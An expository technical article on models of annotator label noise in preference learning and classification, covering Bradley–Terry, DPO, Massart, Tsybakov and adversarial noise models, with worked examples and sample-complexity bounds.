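# Models of label noise in learning from human feedback and their assumptions

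## What a model of annotator error says

Label noise is the presence of wrong labels in a machine-learning system's training data. The labels come from people who sort, rate or compare items, and who sometimes misread, get tired, guess or share misconceptions. A model of label noise is a set of assumptions about these errors: how common they are, which items they affect, and whether a second annotator would repeat them. Every method that learns from human labels relies on such assumptions, stated or not, even if the assumption is only that all labels are correct.

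### One comparison

Developers of language models often collect labels by showing a person a prompt and two responses and asking which response is better. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors to produce labels for InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. To speed up the work, the contractors ranked four to nine responses at a time. A ranking of nine contains 36 pairwise comparisons.

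In a single comparison, the item x is the prompt and its two responses. The *target* is the correct label, here the better response. The learning algorithm has to predict the target but is given the *label*, which is the contractor's pick, instead. The *flip rate*, η(x), is the probability that the label for item x differs from the target; η without an argument stands for a constant rate or an upper bound. At a flip rate of 1/2 the label carries no information about the target, and above 1/2 it is wrong more often than right.

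Extra labels can help much more in one dataset than in another with the same average flip rate. Suppose that 20% of all labels are wrong. If every item has a flip rate of 0.2, a majority vote among nine annotators who err independently is wrong only about 2% of the time. If annotators are instead always right on four fifths of the items and always wrong on the rest, the majority vote is still wrong 20% of the time, because all nine people make the same mistakes. An error that annotators make on the same item more than half the time is a *systematic error*, and with more labels the majority vote converges on the wrong answer. Much of the theory and practice of learning from people therefore depends on whether annotators are right more often than wrong on every item or only on average.

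Inferring an error rate from the rate at which annotators agree requires a noise model. The contractors who labeled training data for Ouyang and colleagues agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. If every item had the same flip rate and the contractors erred independently, that figure would imply a flip rate of about 16%. It would fit equally well if they never erred on 45% of the items and chose labels by coin toss on the other 55%, which gives an average flip rate of 27%. Mistakes that all the annotators share also count as agreement.

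### Labels for classification

The older theory concerns classification, the task of assigning items to categories. Binary classification uses two categories, such as "spam" and "not spam". A learning algorithm, or learner, receives labeled items and selects a predictor from a class of candidates, such as all rules that draw a straight line between the two categories. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) separates two ways of scoring the predictor. Its risk is how often it differs from the correct labels of new items, and its disagreement rate is how often it differs from the labels given, which may be wrong. The learner can measure only disagreement, but the theory's guarantees concern risk. A predictor that reproduced every habitual mistake of the annotators would have a low disagreement rate but a high risk.

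The usual form of guarantee is *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant proposed in 1984. The accuracy parameter ε is the error rate on new items that the predictor must stay below, and the confidence parameter δ is the allowed probability that the learner misses this target because of an unlucky training sample. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the learner must produce a predictor with an error rate under 5% at least 99% of the time. In the standard definition, this must hold for every possible target rule in a given class and every distribution of items. The number of examples may grow only polynomially in 1/ε, 1/δ and the size of the problem, and the learner is efficient if its running time is also polynomial in these quantities. The limits on examples and running time are separate requirements, since a set of labels may contain enough information to identify a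 good predictor even when nobody knows a fast way to find it.

Diochnos adapts the definition to noisy labels. The learner trains on noisy examples but must still reach error ε against clean ones, and it receives an upper bound η below 1/2 on the flip rate. The permitted number of examples may also grow with 1/(1 − 2η), which is 5 at η = 0.4 and 50 at η = 0.49. *Agnostic learning* assumes nothing about how the labels arise, but requires only a predictor close to the best one in the class.

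### Labels for training on preferences

Comparisons of responses serve a different purpose. Developers want a language model that produces better responses, so they need a score for responses that nobody has compared yet. Nearly all of this work starts from a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, and that also underlies chess ratings. The Bradley–Terry model gives each response a hidden reward r, a single number, and sets

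P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

The logistic function σ turns any difference in reward into a probability. The annotator has a 50% chance of preferring either response when their rewards are equal. A reward gap of 1 gives a 73% chance that the annotator prefers the better response, a gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. The probability depends only on the gap, so adding the same constant to the rewards of all responses to a prompt doesn't change it.

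A *reward model* is a model, usually itself a neural network, that learns such scores from comparisons. For each comparison, training minimizes the logistic loss

−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

Suppose the true gap between two responses is 1, and many annotators compare them. If the reward model also assigns a gap of 1, the loss is 0.31 on the 73% of labels that favor the better response and 1.31 on the other 27%, an average of 0.58. Assigning a gap of 0 raises the average to 0.69. Assigning a gap of 3 raises it to 0.86, because the loss on the contrary labels becomes very large. The average loss is lowest at the true gap, so the reward model can learn the gap's size from the share of contrary labels. If every annotator picked the better response every time, the loss would keep falling however large the assigned gap became.

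The reward model then serves as the judge in a second stage. Reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for drifting too far from a reference model, normally the version from which training began. *Direct preference optimization* (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced, merges the two stages. They started from the known solution of the penalized problem: the best language model multiplies the reference model's probability for a response y by e^(r(y)/β), up to a normalizing factor, where β sets the strength of the penalty. Solving for the reward gives

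r(y) = β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + a term that depends only on the prompt,

with π(y) the probability of the response under the new language model and π_ref(y) its probability under the reference. The last term cancels when one reward is subtracted from another. What remains can go straight into the logistic loss, and developers can train the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The Bradley–Terry assumption stays in place, since DPO changes only how the reward is written.

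Bradley–Terry is itself a noise model. If the target is the response with the higher reward, the flip rate on a pair with reward gap g is 1/(1 + e^g), or 27% at a gap of 1. The rate is close to 1/2 for nearly equal responses but stays below it whenever the rewards differ, so the model assumes an annotator who is right more often than wrong on every such pair. The labels can still be very noisy. For one experiment, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) drew 300,000 labels from the Bradley–Terry model, and 33.6% of them differed from their noiseless versions.

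Some researchers add a second layer of error. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) draws a "true" preference from the Bradley–Terry model and then flips it with a constant probability below 1/2. The true preference can already favor the response with the lower reward, so both layers contribute to η(x) as defined here. With a reward gap of 1 and a second-layer flip probability of 10%, the total flip rate rises from 27% to about 32%. Ordinary training on unlimited labels for that pair would recover a gap of 0.78 instead of 1, but would still rank the two responses correctly. If a systematic error leads 70% of annotators to favor the worse response, the same training gives that response the higher reward.

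*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists what the formula assumes about people's preferences: they are transitive, a single number for each response determines them, only differences in that number matter, and comparisons are independent of each other and of who makes them. These assumptions can fail even when nobody makes a mistake. Suppose one person ranks three responses A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, and no assignment of rewards reproduces that cycle. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves that training in such cases finds the Bradley–Terry probabilities closest to the observed ones in Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another),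 with more weight on pairs that appear more often. If the three pairs in the cycle are equally common, the closest fit gives all three responses the same reward and predicts a 50% preference in every pair.

### What a noise model has to specify

A model of annotator error must first specify whether the flip rate is the same for all items or varies with the true class, the item or the annotator. In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) split labeling error into the difficulty of the item, stable tendencies of the annotator, and momentary lapses, such as those caused by fatigue. They applied this scheme to 500 pairs of sentences, for which four annotators had judged whether the second sentence follows from the first. The odds of a wrong label were about nine times higher on ambiguous pairs. Part of that difference may result from the method, because the researchers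 identified ambiguity from the annotations themselves. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with a single flip rate for all items.

A model of annotator error can also limit the size of the flip rate. A bound below 1/2 rules out systematic error only if it holds for every item, not just on average. The standard models, including uniform, class-conditional, Massart and Tsybakov noise, combine a rule about what the flip rate depends on with a rule about its size.

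An independence assumption can apply to items or to people. Ouyang and colleagues found that comparisons from the same ranking task were strongly correlated, so 36 comparisons from one person's ranking are not 36 separate pieces of evidence. When they shuffled all comparisons into one dataset, their reward model overfitted after a single pass, fitting the training comparisons at the expense of new ones. They solved the problem by processing all comparisons for a prompt together. Majority votes rely on independence between people, which is undermined when people find the same items difficult. Chew and colleagues give the example "There is a bird in a cage that can talk", where either the bird or the cage could be the one that talks, and additional readers face the same ambiguity as the first.

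Finally, a noise model has to specify how the errors are chosen. In most models they occur by chance, but in some an adversary who knows the data chooses them to mislead the learner. Diochnos distinguishes what he calls noise, where chance decides which labels the adversary can tamper with, from poisoning attacks, where the adversary also selects the examples, within a budget. Few annotators are malicious, but the adversary is useful in proofs because a guarantee that holds for the worst choice of errors also covers honest mistakes whose pattern nobody can describe, provided there are few enough of them.

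All of this assumes a target, and not every preference has one. Annotators in *Diverging Preferences* (2024) disagreed over how long a response should be, how to format it and when a model should refuse a request. In *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025) distinguish such legitimate variation from misread instructions and misplaced clicks. A researcher can still define a target, such as the choice most people in some population would make, but minority labels then become errors by definition. Alternatively, a researcher can give each annotator a personal target, as Chew and colleagues do in a second version of their framework, and count only the labels that differ from it as errors.

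### Proofs, flipped labels and measurements

Three kinds of evidence bear on these assumptions. A proof starts from a noise model and derives how many labels suffice, how much computing time the task takes, or that no algorithm can succeed. The result holds for any data that satisfy the assumptions, but the proof cannot show whether human annotators satisfy them.

In the second kind, experimenters reverse a known share of the labels in a dataset and train on the result. After proving a bound for their version of DPO, Chowdhury and colleagues did this with a film-review writing task and a set of dialogues from the AI company Anthropic. Such experiments can test large neural networks that do not meet the conditions of the proofs. They show how training responds to the added errors, on top of any already in the dataset.

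Only measurements of real annotators can show which errors people make. Researchers collect several labels per item, compare them with expert judgments, or ask annotators to review their own earlier work. Each of these methods needs a standard of correctness. If that standard is the annotators' consensus, a mistake most of them share will be counted as correct.

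## The main noise models and the error patterns each allows

Theorists model the source of a learner's examples as an *oracle*. A clean oracle draws an item from some distribution and returns it with its correct label. A noise model replaces it with a faulty oracle that fails in a specified way. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025), by Guy Blanc, Yizhi Huang, Tal Malkin and Rocco Servedio, broadly distinguishes "benign" models, in which errors occur at random, from "adversarial" ones.

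### One error rate for all items, or one per class

*Uniform noise* is the simplest model. It has a single flip rate:

P(label ≠ target | x) = η for every item x, with η < 1/2.

*Learning From Noisy Examples* (Angluin and Laird, 1988) introduced the "Classification Noise Process", in which an oracle draws an item and reports its correct label with probability 1 − η and the opposite label otherwise. In the paper's running example, a new customs official learns to recognize smugglers from travelers whose luggage has already been searched. A search sometimes misses a hidden stash, and sometimes an innocent traveler is carrying contraband that someone else planted. Under the model, every traveler, smuggler or innocent, has the same probability η of being mislabeled.

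Angluin and Laird thought the model suited settings where a reliable mechanism selects the items and a separate, unreliable one labels them. Comparison data usually fit that description, since software stores the prompt and both responses exactly and only the annotator's choice may be wrong. As a setting that doesn't fit, Angluin and Laird gave a noisy transmission line, which can garble the item as well as its label.

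They also explained why the flip rate η has to stay below 1/2. Labels with a higher flip rate are still informative, but they fit the opposite rule equally well, with the smaller error rate 1 − η. For example, labels that are wrong 70% of the time under one rule look exactly like labels that are wrong 30% of the time under the opposite rule. Unless the learner has some other reason to rule out the opposite rule, it can choose between the two only by assuming that η is below 1/2.

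Label noise is exactly uniform only when someone adds it on purpose. *Square χPO* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) studies preference labels that a developer reverses at random before storing them, so that no stored label reveals for certain what a person answered. This technique, called randomized response, reverses each label with probability 1/(1 + e^p), where p is a privacy parameter. The probability is 27% when p is 1 and 12% when p is 2.

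*Class-conditional noise* has two flip rates. Let η₊ be the probability that a positive item receives a negative label, and η₋ the probability that a negative item receives a positive one. The usual condition is

η₊ + η₋ < 1.

A positive item receives a positive label with probability 1 − η₊, and a negative item receives one with probability η₋. The condition therefore requires a positive label to be more likely on a positive item than on a negative one. Diochnos traces the model to the original analysis of co-training, a method in which two predictors label data for each other. If only one of the two rates is above zero, the noise is one-sided.

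The condition allows one of the rates to exceed 1/2. Suppose that annotators overlook 60% of spam messages and wrongly mark 5% of legitimate ones as spam. The rates sum to 0.65, so the condition holds. If half of all messages are spam, the overall error rate is 32.5%, so annotators are right more often than not. Yet a majority vote among enough of them would make a systematic error, labeling every spam message legitimate. A learner who knows the two rates can still recover the target by placing the cutoff between 5% and 40% instead of at 50%, because about 40% of the votes on a spam message are for spam, compared with about 5% on a legitimate one. Diochnos sees a practical case for rates above 1/2 in pseudo-labels, which come from an earlier predictor and can inherit its biases.

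Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Bounded Instance- and Label-dependent Label Noise*, let both rates vary from item to item as well, reasoning that people are more likely to mislabel items with misleading content. They require the two rates to sum to less than 1 on each item and set an upper limit on each rate. In their setting, an item's features need not determine its class, so the same message could be spam from one sender and legitimate from another. They proved that the limits alone are enough to determine the best prediction for some items. With limits of 60% and 5%, as in the spam example, a message with under 20% spam votes is more likely legitimate, and one with over 52.5% is more likely spam. A message with 40% falls between these cutoffs and could be either spam that annotators often overlook or an ambiguous message that they label without error. Cheng and colleagues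 resolve such cases by paying for trustworthy labels on a small random sample of them.

### Flip rates that vary from item to item

*Massart noise*, or bounded noise, lets every item have its own flip rate, up to a common limit:

η(x) ≤ η < 1/2 for every item x.

*Distribution-Independent PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and Tzamos, 2019) uses a definition in which a fixed but unknown rule f determines the correct label f(x) for each item x. The learner receives f(x) with probability 1 − η(x) and the opposite label with probability η(x), but does not know η(x). Under this model, annotators may find some items much harder than others, but they are more likely to be right than wrong on every item, and errors on different draws are independent.

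The name comes from Massart and Nédélec (2006), in *Risk bounds for statistical learning*, although Diakonikolas and colleagues point to a very similar model in work by Vladimir Vapnik from 1982. Massart and Nédélec wrote the condition in terms of p(x), the probability that item x receives a positive label:

|2p(x) − 1| ≥ h for every item x.

The constant h corresponds to 1 − 2η. At h = 1, repeated labels of the same item always agree, and at h = 0, the condition allows any split of votes. With η = 0.4, h is 0.2, and the votes on every item must split 60 to 40 or more unevenly.

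The two versions define the target differently. For Massart and Nédélec, the target is the Bayes classifier, the rule that predicts the more probable label for each item. Annotators therefore cannot be wrong more often than right, because the majority label is correct by definition. An item on which 80% of annotators pick the worse response meets the condition comfortably, with |2p(x) − 1| = 0.6. In the version with an outside rule f, if f picks the better response, the same item has a flip rate of 0.8 and violates the condition for every permitted η. A guarantee under Massart noise may therefore apply to the truth or only to the majority opinion, depending on which target the proof uses.

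Items near the boundary between two classes cause a different difficulty. Two responses can be so close in quality that the annotator's choice is almost a coin toss, and no limit strictly below 1/2 then covers all items. *Tsybakov noise* gives up the common limit and restricts how many such items there are. In the form that Diochnos gives,

P(η(x) ≥ 1/2 − t) ≤ A · t^(α/(1−α)) for every t between 0 and 1/2,

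where the probability is over randomly drawn items, A is a positive constant and α lies between 0 and 1. With α = 1/2 the exponent is 1. If A is also 1, at most 10% of items may have a flip rate of 0.4 or more, and at most 1% may have a rate of 0.49 or more. Raising α to 2/3 makes the exponent 2 and lowers these shares to 1% and 0.01%.

The right-hand side shrinks to zero as t does, so the share of items with a flip rate of 1/2 or above must be zero. Tsybakov noise therefore excludes systematic error, as Massart noise does. It is also more general, because any Massart noise satisfies the Tsybakov inequality once A is large enough. For example, if every flip rate is at most 0.4, no items lie within 0.1 of 1/2, and at α = 1/2, A = 10 is enough for the inequality to hold for larger t.

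Massart and Nédélec state a related condition, which they credit to Enno Mammen and Alexandre Tsybakov. If a predictor differs from the target on a share d of the items, its rate of disagreement with the labels must exceed the target's by at least (hd)^θ, for some θ ≥ 1. Massart noise guarantees this with θ = 1. At h = 0.2, a predictor that is wrong on 10% of items then disagrees with the labels at least 2 percentage points more often than the target does. With θ = 2, the guaranteed difference is only 0.04 points, so the labels may be far weaker evidence against the predictor.

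### Adversaries with and without a choice of items

In 1988 Robert Sloan proposed a noise model in which an adversary controls the corrupted labels. Sloan (1989) called it malicious misclassification in his doctoral thesis, *Computational Learning Theory*, and the usual name today is *malicious classification noise*. The oracle draws an item and finds its correct label. The learner receives that label with probability 1 − η. With probability η, an adversary chooses the label instead, and may leave it correct. The adversary has unlimited computing power and knows the target rule, the distribution of items and the internal state of the learning algorithm. It cannot choose which items it labels, because η is the same for every item.

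Diakonikolas and colleagues call this an equivalent formulation of Massart noise, and a short calculation shows why. Suppose that whenever the adversary controls the label of item x, it picks the wrong one with probability q(x). The flip rate of the item is then

η(x) = η · q(x),

which lies somewhere between 0 and η, as Massart noise requires. Conversely, an adversary can reproduce any set of Massart flip rates by choosing q(x) = η(x)/η. To produce flip rates of 40% on hard items and 5% on easy ones from η = 0.4, it uses every opportunity on the hard items and one in eight on the easy ones. It can never reach 41% on any item, since it gets control of each item only 40% of the time.

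The calculation assumes that q(x) depends only on the current item. Diochnos explains that the choices of Sloan's adversary may also depend on earlier examples and on its own earlier decisions, so the labels are no longer independent draws. The adversary could, for instance, make an error on one item and then repeat it on similar items whenever the coin flip permits an error. Similarly, a human annotator's verdict on one pair might depend on the pair before it. Malicious classification noise differs from Massart noise in allowing this dependence.

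Adaptivity does limited damage because the adversary can corrupt a label only when the coin gives it control. Among n labels, the number of wrong ones is therefore at most the number the adversary controls, and uniform noise with the same η would make all of those wrong. An adversary trying to spoil a majority vote on an item can do no better than to flip every label it controls, which reproduces uniform noise. Diochnos remarks on the "naming paradox" that malicious classification noise generally produces fewer wrong labels than uniform noise at the same η.

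In *adversarial corruption*, the adversary sees all n labels and chooses up to c · n of them to change, instead of having them selected at random. *PAC Learning with Nasty Noise*, by Nader Bshouty, Nadav Eiron and Eyal Kushilevitz, introduced a stronger version called nasty noise, in which the adversary sees the sample the learner would have received and can replace whole examples as well as labels. Diochnos classifies both as poisoning attacks.

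An adversary who can choose which labels to change can do more damage by concentrating the changes on certain items. Reversing the majority on an item requires changing just over half of its labels, so with c = 0.1 an adversary can reverse the majority on almost 20% of the items, provided each has many labels. By contrast, under malicious classification noise with η = 0.1, the majority on every item converges on the target. Diochnos applies the same arithmetic to a class of rules that depend only on how many bits in a string are 1. If the strings are long, the sample is large, and the adversary can change slightly more than ε/2 of the labels, any learner that minimizes disagreement with the labels has an error rate of at least ε.

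Robust statistics offers a milder kind of corruption, which Peter Huber proposed in 1964. Zhou and colleagues apply it to preferences. Under *Huber contamination*, each label comes independently from the mixture

(1 − α) · G + α · B,

where G is the clean distribution for that comparison, B is an arbitrary bad one that can differ between comparisons, and α is at most 1/2 (and has nothing to do with Tsybakov's α). If clean labels always equaled the target, this would be Massart noise with limit α. But Zhou and colleagues take the clean distribution for most of their results from the Bradley–Terry model, which already has a flip rate of 27% at a reward gap of 1. Contamination with α = 0.4 can raise it to 0.6 × 27% + 40% = 56%, which is a systematic error. With α = 0.1, the same can happen only to pairs with a reward gap below about 0.22.

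The order of errors also matters. Suppose clean labels are always correct, a bad source gives the wrong answer for 10% of labels, and randomized response reverses 27%. If the bad source acts first, the final flip rate is about 32%. If it acts after randomized response, the rate is about 34%. Zhou and colleagues accordingly obtained weaker guarantees when corruption came after randomized response.

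### No assumption about the labels, or none about the items

In formal terms, *agnostic learning* allows any joint distribution over items and labels, and the learner must find a predictor whose disagreement rate is at most

OPT + ε,

where OPT is the lowest disagreement rate of any predictor in a given class. Diakonikolas and colleagues describe the same setting as one in which an adversary corrupts an arbitrary fraction of the labels. The two descriptions fit together, because one can take any predictor as the target and count each label that differs from it as corrupted. Agnostic learning therefore allows every error pattern. Its weakness lies in the benchmark, which is disagreement with the labels and not with the targets.

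The final model is *malicious noise*, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1985. As in Sloan's model, a coin toss decides when the adversary can act, but here the adversary can replace the entire example, both item and label. Michael Kearns and Ming Li proved that, for any class of rules with at least minimal variety, no learner can reach an error rate below ε if the malicious noise rate is ε/(1 + ε) or higher.

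Diochnos gives a proof that needs only two items. One of them makes up 5% of all draws, and the learner's permitted error is just under 5%, so it must get this rare item right. Two candidate rules agree on the common item and differ on the rare one. At a noise rate of 4.8%, the adversary uses every opportunity to submit the rare item with the wrong label. Honest draws of the rare item make up 95.2% × 5%, or 4.8%, of the data. Right and wrong labels for it are therefore equally common, whichever rule is the target, and no amount of data will distinguish the two rules. An adversary that could change only labels could not do this at the same noise rate, because it would control only 4.8% of the rare item's labels.

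Errors in the items can be harmful even without an adversary. Sloan studied oracles that leave the label unchanged but flip each feature of the item at random with some fixed probability. For many common classes of rules, a learner that minimizes disagreements tolerates this noise only if the flip probability is below ε, but it tolerates malicious classification noise at any rate below 1/2. A developer who chooses the prompts and responses and asks people only to judge them has little exposure to malicious noise. Malicious noise becomes relevant when users write the prompts and decide which responses to rate.

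Applied papers often use different terms, borrowed from the statistics of missing data. Noise "completely at random" is uniform noise, but writers define "at random" and "not at random" differently. Diochnos classifies Massart and Tsybakov noise as "at random" and reserves "not at random" for adversarial noise, but notes that an earlier taxonomy by Benoît Frénay and Michel Verleysen classifies random errors that depend on an item's features as "not at random".

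### Human error patterns and the models that allow them

The table shows which of seven kinds of annotator error in comparisons each of five noise models allows. An item includes the order in which the annotator sees the two responses, and its class is whether the better response comes first or second. The target is the better response, even if most annotators choose the other one. For adversarial corruption, "allowed" assumes that the wrong labels fit within the budget c.

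| Error pattern | Uniform | Class-conditional | Massart | Tsybakov | Adversarial corruption | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slips of attention | allowed | allowed | allowed | allowed | allowed | Every item has the same small flip rate |
| Harder items | excluded | excluded | allowed up to a limit below 1/2 | allowed, even near 1/2 if such items are rare | allowed | Flip rates differ within a class, but annotators are still right more often than wrong |
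| Habit of choosing the first response | excluded | allowed | allowed if the habit decides fewer than half of the picks | allowed if the habit decides fewer than half of the picks | allowed | Errors occur only when the better response comes second |
| Shared misconception | excluded | excluded | excluded | excluded | allowed | The flip rate exceeds 1/2, but only on the items concerned |
| Preference for length | excluded | excluded | allowed if weak | allowed if weak | allowed | The flip rate depends on the difference in length, and a strong preference outweighs quality |
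| One careless annotator | allowed if assignment is random | allowed if assignment is random | allowed if assignment is random | allowed if assignment is random | allowed | Random assignment spreads one person's errors evenly over the items |
| Coordinated attack | excluded | excluded | excluded | excluded | allowed | The attackers choose the items and can push flip rates above 1/2 |

All seven table entries for Massart noise also apply to malicious classification noise, although the latter also allows errors that depend on earlier ones. Agnostic learning would have "allowed" in every row.

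Several entries depend on how a developer collects and stores the data. For example, an annotator might pick the first response without reading in 60% of comparisons and always be right in the rest. The flip rate is then zero when the better response comes first and 60% when it comes second. This is class-conditional noise, since the two rates sum to less than 1, but it violates the Massart condition. If the developer shows each pair in random order and then discards the order, the flip rate becomes 30% for every pair. Shuffling therefore turns the systematic error into uniform noise, and it would do so unless the annotator always chose the first response.

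Swapping the order of the responses does not remove a preference for length, because the longer response is longer in either position. Suppose that annotators choose the worse response 30% of the time when it is slightly longer and 60% of the time when it is much longer. The Massart condition then holds for a dataset whose paired responses are similar in length and fails for one with large differences. Sorting the comparisons into "longer is better" and "shorter is better" would make the noise class-conditional only if the preference were equally strong at every difference in length.

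The pattern of errors can depend heavily on how work is assigned to annotators. If one annotator in ten tosses a coin and the other nine are always right, random assignment gives every item a flip rate of 5%. If the coin-tosser handles all the medical questions, the flip rate on those questions is 50%, which neither Massart nor Tsybakov noise allows. An annotator who misreads the scale and reverses every answer causes a uniform flip rate of 10% under random assignment, but a rate of 100% on the medical questions if they handle all of them. For data from multiple annotators, such as crowdsourced labels, Diochnos mentions models that give each source of labels its own error rate.

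### A thousand comparisons

A made-up dataset of 1,000 comparisons shows how these models differ. Annotators err independently, with a flip rate of 5% on 700 easy comparisons and 40% on 200 hard ones. The remaining 100 are misleading because the worse response looks better, and 80% of annotators choose it.

With one label per comparison, the expected number of errors is 35 + 80 + 80 = 195, an average error rate of 19.5%. Extra labels affect each group differently.

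| Group | Comparisons | Errors with one label | Errors with a majority of five | Errors with unlimited labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (5%) | 700 | 35 | 1 | 0 |
| Hard (40%) | 200 | 80 | 63 | 0 |
| Misleading (80%) | 100 | 80 | 94 | 100 |
| All | 1,000 | 195 (19.5%) | 159 (15.9%) | 100 (10%) |

Five labels per comparison eliminate almost all errors on the easy comparisons and help a little on the hard ones. They add errors on the misleading comparisons, where a majority vote of five people is more likely to be wrong than a single person's label. Even 25 labels per comparison would leave an error rate of about 13%. If the noise were uniform at 19.5%, five labels would reduce the error rate to 5.4%, and unlimited labels would reduce it to zero.

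The easy and hard groups together fit Massart noise with η = 0.4 and, by Sloan's equivalence, malicious classification noise with the same η. They also satisfy the Tsybakov condition, for example with α = 1/2 and A = 2.3. They do not fit uniform noise, because they have two flip rates. They would fit class-conditional noise only if all the hard comparisons belonged to one class and all the easy ones to the other. The most direct match is a model that Diochnos calls constant-partition classification noise, which divides the items into a fixed number of regions, each with its own flip rate, usually below 1/2.

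Adding the misleading group rules out most of these models. Massart noise and malicious classification noise cap the flip rate at some η below 1/2, so they can't allow the group's rate of 80%. Tsybakov noise fails because 10% of the items have flip rates above 1/2, and its inequality requires that share to vanish as t approaches zero. Huber contamination also fails if the clean flip rates are below 1/2, because with α at most 1/2 the total flip rate stays under 75%.

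Adversarial corruption covers all three groups if the budget is large enough. With a single label per comparison, there are about 195 errors, with some chance variation, so c = 0.22 would almost always be enough. Taking majority votes over more labels lowers the necessary budget towards 0.1, but not below it. Using this model means protecting against the worst possible placement of the errors, even though the annotators did not intend to cause it.

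Agnostic learning also accommodates the full dataset, but the wrong predictor now scores better on its benchmark. A predictor that is correct on every comparison disagrees with 19.5% of the labels. One that is wrong on the 100 misleading comparisons and correct on the rest disagrees with only 13.5%, because it matches 80% of the labels on the misleading comparisons instead of 20%. If the class contains both predictors, a learner that minimizes disagreement will choose the second.

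Collecting votes does not reveal which comparisons are misleading. The majority gets 95% of the votes on easy comparisons, 60% on hard ones and 80% on misleading ones. All three satisfy Massart and Nédélec's condition with h = 0.2, and the misleading comparisons look like ordinary ones of medium difficulty with a 20% flip rate.

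## Proofs about how many labels are needed

If computing time is unlimited and the learner's class of predictors contains the target, the simplest method is to choose the predictor that disagrees with the fewest labels (the "best fit"). Theorists call this method *empirical risk minimization*. The number of labels it needs depends on the noise model, and under some models no number is enough.

### Uniform noise

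A predictor with true error e can disagree with a label in two ways. Either the label is correct and the predictor is wrong, which has probability (1 − η)e under uniform noise, or the label is wrong and the predictor is right, which has probability η(1 − e). The sum is

disagreement rate = η + (1 − 2η)e.

A predictor with a higher true error always disagrees with more of the noisy labels, so with unlimited labels the noise does not change the ranking of predictors. Diochnos points out that this holds even if the class does not contain the target. However, the noise multiplies the difference in disagreement between any two predictors by 1 − 2η. At η = 0.45, the target disagrees with 45% of the labels and a predictor with 5% error disagrees with 45.5%.

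In a finite sample, chance can easily hide a difference of half a percentage point. To rule out every predictor with error ε or more, the learner can measure each disagreement rate to within half the shrunken gap, or ε(1 − 2η)/2. The precision of such a measurement improves only with the square root of the number of labels, so a gap one tenth as wide takes 100 times as many labels. For a class of N predictors, Angluin and Laird proved that

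n ≥ 2 ln(2N/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2η)²)

labels are enough. The table applies this formula to a million predictors, with ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01.

| Flip rate η | Disagreement of the target | Disagreement at 5% error | 1/(1 − 2η)² | Sufficient labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 5% | 1 | 15,300 |
| 0.1 | 10% | 14% | 1.6 | 23,900 |
| 0.3 | 30% | 32% | 6.25 | 95,600 |
| 0.45 | 45% | 45.5% | 100 | 1,530,000 |

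The size of the class matters much less than the noise. A class of a billion predictors would need only about 36% more labels than a class of a million. For infinite classes, the *VC dimension* V replaces ln N, apart from logarithmic factors. V is the largest number of items that the class can label in every possible combination, which is three for straight lines in a plane.

The learner does not need to know the flip rate η in advance. With unlimited labels, the target would disagree with a share η of them and every other predictor with more, so the lowest disagreement rate in the class is an estimate of η. Angluin and Laird's procedure tries upper bounds on η of 1/4, 3/8, 7/16 and so on, with a larger sample each time, until some predictor's disagreement rate falls clearly below the current bound. Diochnos proves that, when the procedure succeeds, the distance from its bound to 1/2 is at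 least a quarter of the distance from η to 1/2. Using the bound in place of η therefore multiplies the number of labels by at most 16.

The lowest disagreement rate can understate the amount of noise when errors are systematic. In the earlier example of 1,000 comparisons, 19.5% of the labels were wrong, but a predictor that copied the annotators' shared mistakes disagreed with only 13.5% of the labels.

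### Massart noise and the speed of learning

When flip rates differ between items, the same calculation works one item at a time. On an item where a predictor agrees with the target, both disagree with the label at the rate η(x). Where they differ, the predictor disagrees at the rate 1 − η(x), which exceeds the target's rate by 1 − 2η(x). Under Massart noise that excess is at least 1 − 2η. Averaging over items gives the inequality that Hanashiro, Shetty and Jaillet (2026), in *Is Multi-Distribution Learning as Easy as PAC Learning*, use:

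excess disagreement ≥ (1 − 2η) · d,

where d is the probability that the predictor differs from the target. With η = 0.4, a predictor that disagrees with the labels one percentage point more often than the target does is wrong on at most 5% of items.

The target still has the lowest disagreement rate, but the ranking of the other predictors can change. A predictor that is wrong on 5% of items, all with a flip rate of zero, has an excess of 5 points. One that is wrong on 10% of items, all with a flip rate of 0.4, has an excess of only 2 points, so it ranks above the first. If the flip rate on some items is above 1/2, 1 − 2η(x) is negative there, and another predictor can have a lower disagreement rate than the target, as happened among the 1,000 comparisons.

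The inequality also explains why error can fall in proportion to 1/n instead of 1/√n, which theorists call a *fast rate*. Only labels on items where a predictor and the target differ affect the comparison between them, since elsewhere both match the label or both miss it. A sample of n labels contains about dn such items, and chance shifts the measured difference in disagreement by about √(d/n). The true difference is at least (1 − 2η)d. Chance can make the predictor look better than the target only if the two are of similar size, which requires d to be no larger than about

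1/((1 − 2η)²n).

As the learner rules out worse predictors, the remaining ones differ from the target on fewer items, and the random variation in the comparison shrinks too. *Fast rates in statistical and online learning* (2015) gives the general principle that the best fit improves quickly if this variation is small compared with the true differences. The Bernstein condition formalizes this by bounding the variance of the difference in terms of its mean. *Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms* (2015) notes that bounded noise satisfies the condition in its most favorable form, with the constant 1/(1 − 2η).

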